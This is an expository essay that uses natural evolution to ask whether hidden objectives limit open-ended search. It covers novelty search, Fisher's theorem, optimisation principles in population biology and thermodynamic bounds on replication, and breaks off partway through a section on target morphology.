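# Natural evolution as a test of whether hidden objectives limit open-ended search

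## Open-ended search, hidden objectives and the appeal to evolution

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a final target. The term is used mainly in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software and other media. The model for open-ended search is biological evolution. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of about a trillion microbial species alone. They add that most scientists believe evolution is open-ended, because as far as anyone knows, the mechanisms that have produced new species for four billion years are still at work. Artificial life researchers would like to write programs that are open-ended in the same way.

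In most automated search, by contrast, someone chooses an objective, a fixed quantity or target against which the program scores candidates. The program keeps the highest scorers, alters them slightly and repeats. Critics of open-ended search argue that it works this way too, and that its designers have only made the objective harder to see. People usually answer with the example of evolution, arguing either that it is creative without an objective or that it is creative even though it has a fixed one, reproduction.

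### Novelty search

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). The paper starts from a problem called deception, in which pursuing an objective can lead a search away from it. For example, a program might breed robots to find their way through a maze, scoring each robot by how close to the exit it stops. If a dead end runs near the exit, robots that enter it score well and leave the most copies. Getting out of the dead end requires moving away from the exit for a while, which lowers the score, so the population stays stuck.

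Novelty search throws the closeness score away. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, set out the procedure. Each robot runs through the maze, and the program records its behaviour, which here means only the position where it stopped. The program then compares that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day. A robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in this collection:

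ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours and "dist" is the researcher's chosen measure of difference. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The most novel robots reproduce, and any robot whose novelty is above a set threshold enters the archive. Once robots have stopped in most of the places that are easy to reach, only a robot that gets somewhere new scores well, and eventually one reaches the exit.

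In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) report that novelty search solved the harder of two test mazes in 39 of 40 runs, while the same algorithm with the closeness score solved it in 3. In a broader test on 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search solved more of them than either the closeness score or random selection. All three methods got worse as the mazes got longer, and none reliably solved many mazes whose shortest path exceeded 80 steps.

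These results concern solving deceptive problems, which is different from producing novelty without end. In the maze, novelty search can keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points long after one has found the exit, and Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find this underwhelming. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and the critics focus on that decision.

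### The charge

A hidden objective is an unstated objective imposed by the selection rule, the judge or the environment. The simplest objection to novelty search is that novelty is itself a hidden objective. Lehman and Stanley answer this in their chapter on the problem with objectives. In their field, an objective describes a region of the search space where the search should go. Novelty specifies no such region, because it depends on what the search has already found. A robot that stops in an empty corner scores high, but an identical robot scores low once many others have stopped there.

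This answer works well if an objective has to be a place, but it is weaker against a critic who looks at the scoring rule. Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the measure of difference stays the same throughout a run. They also say that the researcher must fit the measure to the task. When it is the robot's stopping position, two robots that reach the same corner by quite different routes count as the same, and an ingenious route adds nothing to the score. For a two-legged walking robot, they instead recorded the position of the body every second, since timing is fundamental to walking. That choice was sensible, but it also reflected their hope of seeing the robot walk. Novelty search therefore has a fixed rule but no fixed ranking of candidates, and whether to call the rule an objective depends on whether one cares about the rule or the ranking.

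Other systems rely on a judge. On the website Picbreeder, users breed pictures by picking the ones they like, then publish them for others to continue. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, stress that these users share no common goal. They took six pictures users had bred and made each one the target for the same algorithm. It failed to recover the more complex pictures, and it recovered the simpler ones only in a bloated form. This is decent evidence that no one had been steering towards those pictures, but it does not answer the critic's point, because users still bred every picture on the site by choosing what they liked.

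Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further and include an observer in the definition. They call a system open-ended for a given observer if, however much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come, and if seeing more of the history makes any given later product easier to predict. What counts as interesting depends on the observer's loss function, the rule for measuring prediction errors, which the definition requires to be fixed in advance. The observer only watches, so this loss function is not a hidden objective, though a critic could call it one. It becomes one when someone uses it to choose what survives, and some systems come close to that. The blogger kingcnut's *Review Essay* describes a method called OMNI, in which a language model stands in for human taste by scoring how interesting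 candidate tasks are.

The environment is the last possible source of a hidden objective. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search depends on it, since walls limit where a robot can stop and physics limits how a biped can move. When they removed a maze's outer wall, the robot had so many places to go that novelty search could no longer reliably find the exit. Hughes and colleagues give a larger example, an agent called AdA that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. The designers' choice of world had roughly determined how far the search could go.

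### A race, an entrance exam and a fence

It would be odd, though, to say that a wall has a preference about where the robot ends up. The charge conflates things that need separate names.

An objective ranks candidates, and a better result always counts for more, as a faster time does in a race. A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition for leaving descendants, with no extra credit for exceeding it. An entrance exam that admits everyone with half marks works the same way. A constraint limits where a search can go without ranking the places it can reach, just as a fence round a field limits where people can walk.

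The two rules have different effects over many generations. If only the fastest runners leave descendants, the population becomes specialised for speed, and any trait that slows a runner by a tenth of a second disappears. When everyone who passes an exam leaves descendants, the population can still vary in everything the exam does not test. A constraint of this kind does not by itself push the population in any direction, but it limits the possible variations. The population may eventually try them all, after which nothing new can appear. A constraint can therefore end novelty without being an objective, which is the most likely explanation of what happened to AdA.

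Scarcity can turn a pass/fail criterion into a ranking, which matters a good deal for evolution. Suppose the school has a hundred places and a thousand candidates pass. It now has to choose among them, and if it chooses by marks, the candidates are competing for the highest marks, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

Supporters of open-ended search accept the use of criteria. Hughes and colleagues recount conditions that Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. The first is that individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the second is that the evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. The critic therefore has to show that a criterion ranks individuals, not just that one exists.

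### Selection in outline

Natural selection requires variation and inheritance. Organisms of the same species differ from one another, partly because copying errors and reshuffling give them different genes, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. More offspring are born than can survive. If mice with darker coats escape owls more often on dark ground, they leave more young, the young tend to be dark, and the population darkens without anyone intending it or scoring the mice.

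Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. Because it is expected success, luck doesn't count: a dark mouse killed by lightning still belongs to a fit type. Fitness also depends on the environment, since the same dark coat is a handicap on pale sand. Evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that breeds populations of candidate solutions, uses the word in nearly the opposite way. The programmer first writes a fitness function, which the computer uses to select the candidates that reproduce, whereas in nature reproduction comes first and biologists work out the fitness from it. Packard and colleagues call a score fixed beforehand "extrinsic" and remark that one might count it as a shortcoming in a model of open-ended evolution. Whether natural fitness still behaves like a quantity that selection always increases is a contested mathematical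 question.

A niche is the set of resources, conditions and other species on which a type of organism depends. Packard and colleagues report that the biologist Michael Hochberg and his colleagues divide innovations into those that make an organism more efficient at the life it already leads and those that open up a new niche. A race could explain the first kind quite well, but people have the second kind in mind when they call evolution creative.

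### The two replies

The charge joins two claims. One is that every open-ended search has a hidden objective, and the other is that a hidden objective always limits novelty. The first reply denies the former:

1. Natural evolution has no objective. Reproduction is at most a minimal criterion, and no organism or trait is the target.
2. Natural evolution produces new kinds of organism, with new ways of life, and there is no point after which no more appear.
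3. So a search can produce unbounded novelty of that kind without an objective, stated or hidden.

Lehman and Stanley call natural evolution a non-objective search because it is not searching for a final organism, and they suggest that most innovation comes from founding new niches. In their 2015 book for a general audience, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that pursuing measured goals gets in the way of great achievements. Woolley and Stanley add that neither flight nor human-level intelligence was anyone's goal at the outset.

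All of this is evidence against evolution having a target. But an objective can also be a quantity with no upper limit, such as speed in a race, and the absence of a final organism does not rule that out. Against this kind of objective, Lehman and Stanley argue that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so if reproduction were the objective, most of what we admire in evolution would count as a step backwards. Smus, in his reading notes on the book, raises the same puzzle, that bacteria already reproduce successfully. The argument would be stronger if elephants and bacteria competed for the same resources.

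The comparison as stated is between organisms in different niches, but fitness is relative to an environment. A slow-breeding elephant may still outbreed the other elephants around it.

The second reply denies the other half of the charge:

1. Natural evolution has a fixed objective, reproduction under unchanging physical law.
2. Natural evolution produces new kinds of organism, with new ways of life, and there is no point after which no more appear.
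3. So a fixed objective does not always limit novelty of that kind.

Some of the best support for this reply comes from Lehman and Stanley themselves. In the chapter that calls evolution a non-objective search, they also write that it succeeds by exploring many ways of life while optimising reproduction, a behaviour largely unrelated to what is interesting about its discoveries. Elsewhere they describe artificial worlds as having "no final objective other than survival and replication". That phrase can support either the first reply or this one, depending on whether a reader stresses "no final objective" or "other than survival and replication". Their most careful statement, in *Abandoning Objectives*, is that one can reasonably view evolution as partly a passive kind of novelty search subject to minimal criteria, though they add that there is no evidence that it searches for novelty explicitly.

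Few authors argue that evolution itself has a hidden objective that limits what it can invent. The philosophically minded biologist Daniel McShea comes nearest. In *Evolutionary Success* (2023), he describes how selection might seem to contain its own standard of success, much as tennis does, because competition produces winners, and the winners are those whose offspring are present later on. The evolutionary biologist Harold de Vladar, in his 2015 review of the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, says that evolutionary theory largely assumes the optimisation of an objective, and he welcomes the book's attempt to rethink it. He finds the book's wider claims one-sided and hard to test, since one can always find stepping stones after the fact, but still thinks it is largely right. Neither McShea's analogy nor de Vladar's remark includes the claim that such an objective has limited what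 evolution can invent.

Nobody can consistently assert both replies, because their first premises contradict each other. A defender can switch between them easily only by changing the meaning of "objective" from a ranking to a bare requirement. A defender could instead argue that if evolution has no objective, the first half of the charge is false, and if it has one, the second half is false. Given the second premise, which both replies share, this argument is valid and defeats a critic who insists on both halves. But a designer still wouldn't know whether to remove the objective or stop worrying about it.

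Defending the first reply requires showing that reproduction works like the exam, even though food and space are scarce and scarcity tends to turn exams into races. Defending the second requires showing that a single quantity ranks types in the same way whatever rivals are present. The fact that all organisms have to reproduce does not establish the second reply, since a minimal criterion would require the same. Evolution might also resemble novelty search, where a fixed rule produces a constantly changing ranking.

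### What a single example can prove

The word "always" makes the second half of the charge easy to disprove. A single search with a hidden objective and unbounded novelty would be enough, just as one heavy smoker who lives to a hundred refutes the claim that smoking always kills people young. But the smoker's long life doesn't show that cigarettes are safe. Similarly, the search would show that a hidden objective and unbounded novelty can occur together, but not how often they do or under what conditions.

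Evolution's conditions are unusual. It has had a planet and billions of years, and reproduction, if it is an objective, does not specify what a successful organism should look like. The exit of a maze does specify where the robot should stop, and a language model's taste may favour some kinds of task over others, so evolution's record is poor evidence that objectives like those are harmless.

The first reply has a similar limit. If evolution has no objective, then search without an objective is possible. But that doesn't refute a critic who claims only that the programs people have written contain hidden objectives.

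Both replies also require the novelty to be unbounded, and no record of past novelty can establish that by itself. Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon from those that are open-ended on any timescale. AdA's horizon was about a month. Evolution has run for four billion years, which is far longer but still finite, and a process with a very distant horizon would have left the same kind of record so far.

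## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Both replies depend on what the need to reproduce does to a population over many generations. If selection always increased some quantity, that quantity would be an objective in the strict sense, because it would rank every organism on one scale. Many biologists write as though fitness were such a quantity. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes three ecology textbooks that assume this, but reports that most population geneticists, who use mathematics to study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify it.

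### Fisher's theorem and the hill

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, it comes to

change in mean fitness = V / W̄

Here W̄ is the population's mean fitness, the average number of offspring per organism. V is the additive genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much organisms differ in fitness because of the average effects of the genes they carry. A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Most biologists therefore took Fisher to mean that selection can never lower mean fitness.

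This reading suited the adaptive landscape, a picture that Fisher's rival Sewall Wright had drawn. Each point on the landscape stands for a set of gene frequencies, its height is the population's mean fitness, and selection drives the population uphill. According to Frank and Slatkin's *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (1992), Fisher detested the picture. One of his objections was that a species' average growth rate has to hover around zero however long selection goes on, because a species whose rate stayed above zero would overrun the world and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out.

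The hill-climbing picture holds in some models. If a single gene affects survival, mating is random and no type's fitness depends on how common it is, mean fitness rises until it reaches a peak. Birch argues that the result fails once these conditions are relaxed.

### Selection that lowers mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows one way this happens. Suppose bacteria live in pairs. Sharers secrete an enzyme that breaks down food for both cells, while cheats save resources by not making it. The table gives invented figures for the number of offspring each cell leaves.

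| | Partner shares | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Sharer | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

A cheat leaves more offspring than a sharer whichever partner it has. If a fraction p of the cells are sharers and pairs form at random, a sharer leaves 3p offspring on average and a cheat leaves 1 + 4p, so cheats spread from any starting point. As they spread, the population's mean fitness, 1 + 3p − p², falls from 3 when all cells share to 1 when all cells cheat. Selection alone has cut the average number of offspring by two thirds.

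Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Cheats do well because they can exploit sharers, but as cheats become more common, the fitness of both types falls.

Mean fitness can also fall without frequency dependence. The standard citation is a 1964 paper by the statistician P. A. P. Moran. In his two-gene model, mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. In a simpler example, organisms carry either version A or a of one gene, and either B or b of another. The matched combinations AB and ab leave 1.2 offspring on average, and the mismatched ones leave 1. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.2. If mating is random and the genes reshuffle freely, half the matings join unlike parents, and half of those parents' offspring are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation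 is therefore mismatched, and mean fitness drops to 1.15.

Selection can't prevent this, because neither version of either gene is better on average than the other. The parents' fitness came from combinations of genes, which their offspring may not inherit intact.

### What Fisher seems to have meant

Fisher claimed that his theorem was exact, yet he knew that mean fitness could fall and had constructed an example himself. The geneticist George Price proposed a way out of this puzzle in 1972, and the mathematician Warren Ewens later developed it. On their reading, the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Frank and Slatkin write the whole change as a sum:

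W̄′(E′) − W̄(E) = [W̄′(E) − W̄(E)] + [W̄′(E′) − W̄′(E)]

W̄ is the mean fitness of the present generation and W̄′ that of the next, while E and E′ are the present and next environments. W̄′(E) is the mean fitness the next generation would have if every type kept its present fitness. Fisher's theorem concerns the first bracket, which is never negative. The second bracket is what Fisher called the deterioration of the environment, and he counted gene frequencies as part of the environment.

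The bacteria illustrate the split. When 90% of them are sharers, mean fitness is 2.89. One generation later, 84% are sharers. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would have risen by 0.11, exactly what the theorem gives. But both types now meet more cheats, which lowers the mean by 0.19, so overall it falls by about 0.07.

Frank and Slatkin think this partition is useful and apply it to a puzzle about birds. Birds that lay larger clutches often leave more young, and the differences are partly inherited, yet average clutch size stays the same. In a model by Fred Cooke and colleagues, a bird that is more aggressive than its neighbours holds a larger territory and can raise more young. If selection makes every bird 10% more aggressive, no bird gains any land, so crowding cancels the effect of selection even though selection remains strong throughout.

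Price himself complained that the theorem measures fitness against a shifting standard, and said that one with a fixed standard would be much more interesting. Birch objects to describing the first bracket as the effect of selection. In the example of the bacteria, selection alone makes cheats more common, but the theorem counts the harm they do as environmental change. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading the first bracket as the effect selection would have in a constant environment. Birch replies that when fitness depends on gene frequencies, selection cannot act without changing this "environment", so Okasha's reading only restates the point that mean fitness would rise without frequency dependence or gene interactions.

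Either way, the quantity in Fisher's theorem starts afresh from the current population in every generation, so it cannot serve as a fixed objective.

### Four meanings of "maximise"

Mean population fitness is only one thing that selection might maximise. Birch separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individual organisms, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about the direction it moves. In the table, "phenotype" means an organism's set of traits, including its behaviour.

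| Claim | Birch's verdict |
|---|---|
| A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum. | True in simple one-gene models; very doubtful with several genes, and worse with frequency dependence. |
| Selection reliably pushes mean fitness upwards. | It fails for the same reasons, and Fisher's theorem does not rescue it. |
| A population is stable exactly when every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it. | Theory supports it only with added assumptions about the population's history and genes. |
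| Selection reliably moves a population towards that state. | Theory leaves it open, and some models go round in circles instead. |

The claim about individuals at a stable point is the most promising. It holds in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, where a population of cheats is as badly off as it could be. Each cell leaves one offspring and would leave none if it shared, so every cell is doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

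Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case for the idea that natural selection maximises fitness. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so in every generation some children inherit two sickle-cell copies and others inherit none. The population is stable, but many people in it don't have the fittest phenotype.

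The biologist Peter Hammerstein answers that such a population is like a streetcar at a temporary stop. Sooner or later a mutation may give protection without the disease, and evolution will move on until it reaches a final stop where every individual has the best available phenotype. Birch accepts the argument provided that the right mutations arise and the pressures on the trait stay the same for long enough. Whether these conditions are met depends on the history of each trait and can't be determined mathematically.

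### Grafen's defence

The biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to justify describing organisms as maximisers. He argues that selection tends to produce organisms that behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, even if they have no intentions. In his Formal Darwinism project, he tries to prove this by connecting Price's equation for how selection changes gene frequencies to the economist's mathematical description of an agent choosing the best option from a set.

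He proves four links between them. If every organism has the best available phenotype, selection has no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If all organisms fall equally short of the best phenotype, selection again has no differences to act on, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. If organisms differ in fitness, the frequency of each gene changes in proportion to its covariance with fitness.

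These links do more than restate the idea of a stable point, because two of them describe populations that are still evolving. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour by replacing an organism's own reproduction with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. He concludes that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization".

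Birch thinks this goes too far, and his main counterexample is one that Grafen had already raised. Suppose that organisms with one copy each of genes A and B have the best phenotype, and that the whole population is of this kind. All four links hold. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring have two copies of A and another quarter have two copies of B, so half the offspring lack the best phenotype. The proofs also assume no mutation, and Grafen's versions leave out frequency dependence. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested treating the mix of phenotypes in the population as part of the environment. The mathematics then still holds, but the best phenotype may change whenever the mix does.

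Grafen's position still has merit, because biologists who assume that animals maximise some stand-in for fitness, such as the rate at which they gather food, often predict behaviour well. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, explain why. When evolution has reached equilibrium, the surviving type is the best possible response to the environment it lives in, so a biologist who measures that environment can often work out the type by maximising fitness within it. But the biologist can't use this method to predict where evolution will end up, because the environment is itself partly a product of evolution and can change as organisms adapt to it.

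### When one ranking is enough

The remaining question is whether some other quantity, perhaps one that nobody has named, always increases. Such a quantity is an optimisation principle: a single function of an organism's traits that selection always increases, whatever types are present. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, proved exactly when one exists. Their theorem uses these symbols:

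- X is a type of organism, described by its inherited traits.
- E is the environment, meaning everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other organisms.
- ρ(X, E) is the long-run average growth rate that type X would have in environment E. A positive value means that the type spreads and a negative value that it dwindles.
- ψ(X) is a number that depends only on the type. It works as a measure of how well the type copes.
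- φ(E) is a number that depends only on the environment. It works as a measure of how good the environment is.
- "sign" means that only whether a quantity is positive, negative or zero matters, and its size does not.

An optimisation principle exists if and only if it is possible to find functions ψ and φ such that

sign[ρ(X, E)] = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

for every type and every environment that the types under study can bring about. The principle is then ψ itself.

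A short argument shows that the equation is sufficient. Suppose type X has settled in, so that its long-run growth rate is zero. Then ψ(X) + φ(E) = 0, and so φ(E) = −ψ(X). If a few individuals of a new type Y appear, their growth rate in the environment set by X, called Y's invasion fitness, has the same sign as ψ(Y) − ψ(X). Y spreads only if ψ(Y) is greater than ψ(X), so each successful invasion raises ψ. The converse, that no more complicated arrangement can produce a single ranking, takes longer to prove.

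Since φ(E) equals −ψ(X) for a settled type, every rise in ψ lowers the quality of the environment by the same amount. Where selection maximises anything, it therefore also drives the environment towards the worst state in which any available type can survive. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle.

The definition requires ψ to peak where evolution stops, whatever limits there are on the available types. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that without this condition the idea would be empty, because anyone could wait to see where evolution stopped and then write down a function that peaks there. The theorem also assumes that populations are large, and that either organisms copy themselves or genetic obstacles like the sickle-cell case do not last.

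### A race for one resource

Competition for a single resource satisfies the equation. Suppose two types of microbe live in a tank with a steady inflow of food, and let R be the concentration of food in the water. Type A divides at a rate of 0.5R a day and dies at a rate of 1 a day, so its growth rate is 0.5R − 1. Type B divides at a rate of 0.2R a day and dies at a rate of 0.2 a day, so its growth rate is 0.2R − 0.2.

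Type A stops growing when the food concentration, R, falls to 2, and type B when it falls to 1. When food is plentiful, at R = 10, A grows at a rate of 4 a day and B at only 1.8, so A becomes more common at first. But as A multiplies, it reduces R to 2, where B still grows at 0.2 a day. B keeps multiplying until R falls to 1, where A shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a day and disappears.

In the theorem's terms, φ(E) is R and ψ(X) is minus the concentration at which a type breaks even, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. The type that can survive at the lowest concentration always wins, however many types enter the tank. Metz and colleagues trace this rule through several decades of theory and cite early laboratory experiments, including some with algae, that support it.

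In this case, selection does have an objective in the strict sense. It favours the type that can live on the least food, even though that type reproduces more slowly. This ranking depends on the food supply settling to a steady level. If the supply keeps rising and falling, one type may do better when food is plentiful and another when it is scarce, and a single number no longer describes the environment.

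### Three types in a circle

In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described three kinds of male side-blotched lizard, each with a different way of getting mates. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take over the territories of blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males sneak matings, which works against orange-throated males, who have too much territory to watch, but fails against blue-throated males, who guard their mates closely. Each kind can therefore spread when the kind it outcompetes is common.

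Suppose there were an optimisation principle ψ for these lizards. Orange spreads among blue, so ψ(orange) > ψ(blue). Blue spreads among yellow, so ψ(blue) > ψ(yellow). Yellow spreads among orange, so ψ(yellow) > ψ(orange). Together, these inequalities make ψ(orange) greater than itself, which is impossible. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that one such cycle rules out an optimisation principle, however many other types can be ranked consistently.

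Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied a similar circle in bacteria in 2002. Some strains make a toxin called colicin, which kills sensitive cells. Resistant cells survive the toxin and grow faster than the cells that make it, because making it slows growth. Sensitive cells grow faster still, because resistance also slows growth. The circle depends on how the cells are spread out, since toxin-makers need enough of their own kind nearby to poison their rivals.

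Coexistence rules out a single ranking, as circles do. Suppose one strain lives mainly on glucose and another mainly on acetate, and each spreads when it is rare because its own food is then plentiful. The glucose strain's spread requires ψ(glucose strain) > ψ(acetate strain), and the acetate strain's spread requires the opposite. In general, if two types can each invade the other, neither can rank higher. Metz and colleagues conclude more broadly that evolution cannot split one type into several when the environment acts through a single number.

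The coexistence of many species is therefore good evidence against a single scale for all of life. Exact ties could in principle allow coexistence, and some species may be losing too slowly for anyone to notice, but neither plausibly explains why a forest contains so many species.

Metz and colleagues call optimisation principles a special case, and Gyllenberg and colleagues say these principles appear often in textbooks because modellers like simple mathematics. Calling them a special case is a judgement about the range of possible models. Nobody has counted how often they hold in nature, and they may hold quite often for a single trait under steady conditions.

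### Whether passing is enough

Even if selection has no universal ranking, it favours those that reproduce more among rivals for the same resource. Lehman and Stanley are therefore wrong, in that case, to treat reproduction as a minimal criterion with no credit for exceeding it.

Suppose two strains of bacteria live on the same food and start in equal numbers. Both leave descendants in every generation, so both meet the minimal criterion of reproducing, but one leaves 1% more than the other. Food shortages kill cells of both strains alike and keep the total steady, while the ratio between the strains grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. After 1,000 generations, or about six weeks if a generation takes an hour, the ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000 to 1, whereas under a true minimal criterion it would still be 1 to 1.

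Letting luck decide who gets a place makes no difference. Metz and colleagues give the example of birds that need nest sites. To add simple numbers, suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises 3 young, and half of all birds survive the winter. In spring, 200 birds compete for the sites, which are assigned at random, and the losers leave. Each bird has a one-in-two chance of a site, so on average it contributes exactly one bird to the next spring's population.

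Now a mutant appears that can raise 5 young. It has the same chance of a site as any other bird, but on average it contributes 1.5 birds to the following spring, counting itself if it survives. The mutants increase by half each year at first, because they leave more young to compete for sites. By the time they have taken over, 300 birds are competing for the same 100 sites, and the average contribution is back to one. Scarcity therefore makes passing competitive even when nobody chooses among those who pass.

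Things are different when two types don't compete. If one strain lives on a food that the other cannot use, its extra offspring crowd only their own kind, until the average cell again leaves just one surviving descendant. Dividing 1% faster therefore gives a strain no lasting gain over the other, and the numbers of each depend on how much of its food there is. Each strain only needs to keep replacing itself, which is very close to a minimal criterion.

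Lehman and Stanley compare bacteria with complex organisms that breed more slowly, such as elephants, and that live in different niches. Any species whose numbers stay steady over the long run has a growth rate of zero, whether it divides every hour or bears a calf every few years, so breeding slowly has not put the elephant at a disadvantage. Even within one niche the slower breeder may win, as type B did in the tank. The comparison therefore shows that evolution does not maximise the raw speed of reproduction, but it leaves open whether elephants compete with one another.

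The minimal-criterion reading also fits differences that have no effect on reproduction, which can accumulate by chance, and it briefly fits an organism that enters an empty niche. The first plant to reach a bare island needs only to survive and set seed, and it can do both badly. But its descendants will vary and soon fill the available ground, and then a 1% reproductive advantage starts to matter. If most innovation comes from founding new niches, as Lehman and Stanley suggest, the founders may need only to meet the minimal criterion, but nearly everything that happens afterwards depends on competition.

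### A fixed rule without a fixed ranking

Natural selection need not favour the same traits in every population, or keep favouring the same traits within one. A type X always becomes more common when its growth rate ρ(X, E) in environment E is positive, and rarer when it is negative. But this rule doesn't rank any two organisms until we specify the environment, which includes the organisms already there. When the environment affects growth through a single number, as in the tank, the ranking stays the same. Among the lizards, the ranking depends on which throat colour is common.

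Novelty search also has a fixed rule and a changing ranking, but an old solution earns little reward for as long as it stays in the archive. Evolution has no such archive, so yellow-throated lizards can prosper again whenever orange-throated ones become common.

A critic could still call reproductive success the objective and say that evolution maximises it afresh at every moment, and the mathematics doesn't rule this out. But it would be an odd objective, because success brings crowding and stronger rivals, which return the winner's growth rate to zero. By that measure, after four billion years of selection, a stable elephant population scores no higher than the first stable population of bacteria.

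## Whether a fixed law or a fixed goal must limit novelty

Which organisms reproduce most depends on their surroundings, but the laws of physics have applied to every organism in the same way for four billion years. The second reply relies on this constancy when it describes evolution's objective as reproduction under unchanging physical law. Physics might give evolution an objective, so that organisms that do more of some physical thing always win, or it might only limit what can evolve. A critic could also claim more broadly that a search must eventually run out of new ways to meet any fixed goal, physical or not. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

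### Heat as an objective

Living things dissipate energy, meaning they turn concentrated energy, such as the energy in sugar, into heat. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) derives the least heat that an organism must give off to copy itself. This result is narrower than the idea, which many readers credit to the physicist Jeremy England, that life tends to increase dissipation. If selection always favoured whatever dissipates most, heat output would be evolution's objective.

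The derivation starts from the reversibility of atomic motion. Anything that atoms do, they could in principle do backwards. For a system at a steady temperature T,

probability of a change / probability of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the change releases, and kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. A change that almost never reverses must therefore release a lot of heat. England extends this from single arrangements of atoms to broad conditions such as "one bacterium in a broth" by adding a term for changes in internal order.

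The reverse of a bacterium dividing would be one of the two cells turning back into the food it was made from. England sets an upper limit on the chance of this by estimating how likely it is that all of the roughly 1.6 billion bonds in a cell's proteins would break by themselves within one 20-minute division, when a single bond typically lasts 600 years. The chance is so small that the gut bacterium *E. coli* must give off at least about 75 kT of heat per bond. In a rich broth it gives off about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum.

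A cell that gives off ten times the minimum heat satisfies the law no better than one that gives off just the minimum, though England is impressed by how little heat the bacterium wastes. He hopes for later work on the "physical constraints obeyed by natural selection", and "constraints" is the right word because the minimum can rule out one kind of replicator without ranking the others. For example, he considers an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour. The copying must release at least about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts much longer than RNA, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would need 16, which is more than the reaction can supply.

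Someone could still argue that selection favours fast growth and that fast growth costs heat. The published version of England's bound seems to support this, since it sets the minimum dissipation per copy at ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which each one decays into its original ingredients. But selection doesn't always favour speed, as the slower microbe's victory in the tank showed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also argues that the bound cannot connect the two rates at all. For a population of n replicators, he shows, it becomes

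dissipation per copy ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

As n grows, the right-hand side eventually exceeds any finite amount, but a real copy dissipates only a finite amount. So no replicator can have both a fixed rate of copying and a fixed rate of decay into its ingredients. Real bacteria die by turning into debris, not back into sugar and oxygen. This process is separate from copying, and Kolchinsky finds no universal law that connects the two. He does not dispute the general link between heat and irreversibility.

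The side-blotched lizards provide a simpler test. Their three colours displace one another in a circle, so heat output can't rise with every takeover, and neither can any other physical quantity that depends only on the type of organism. The biosphere may well give off more heat now than when it was young, because there is more life in it. But heat can be a by-product of growth without determining which organisms spread.

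Physical law doesn't even single out reproduction, since the atoms of a dead cell obey the same equations as those of a living one. England imagines showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and having them count the healthy bacteria in each. A physicist can ask how quickly bacteria multiply only after someone has decided what counts as a bacterium.

### Uncertainty and a target for evolution

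Fields and Levin (2020), in *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, suggest that evolution, like development, can reach the same end from different starting points. In development, a target morphology is the shape at which an embryo or a regenerating limb stops growing and remodelling itself. Tadpoles whose facial organs are in the wrong places, for example, still mostly turn into normal frogs. On the far larger scale of evolution, Fields and Levin would expect a wide range of beginnings to lead to some cells living inside others, cells forming bodies, and bodies forming social groups.

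They regard all of these steps as ways to make the surroundings less uncertain. They build on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's argument that every living system has to limit the unpredictability of its environment. For example, a reproducing cell in a harsh environment can surround itself with offspring that don't reproduce, which form a body that protects it.

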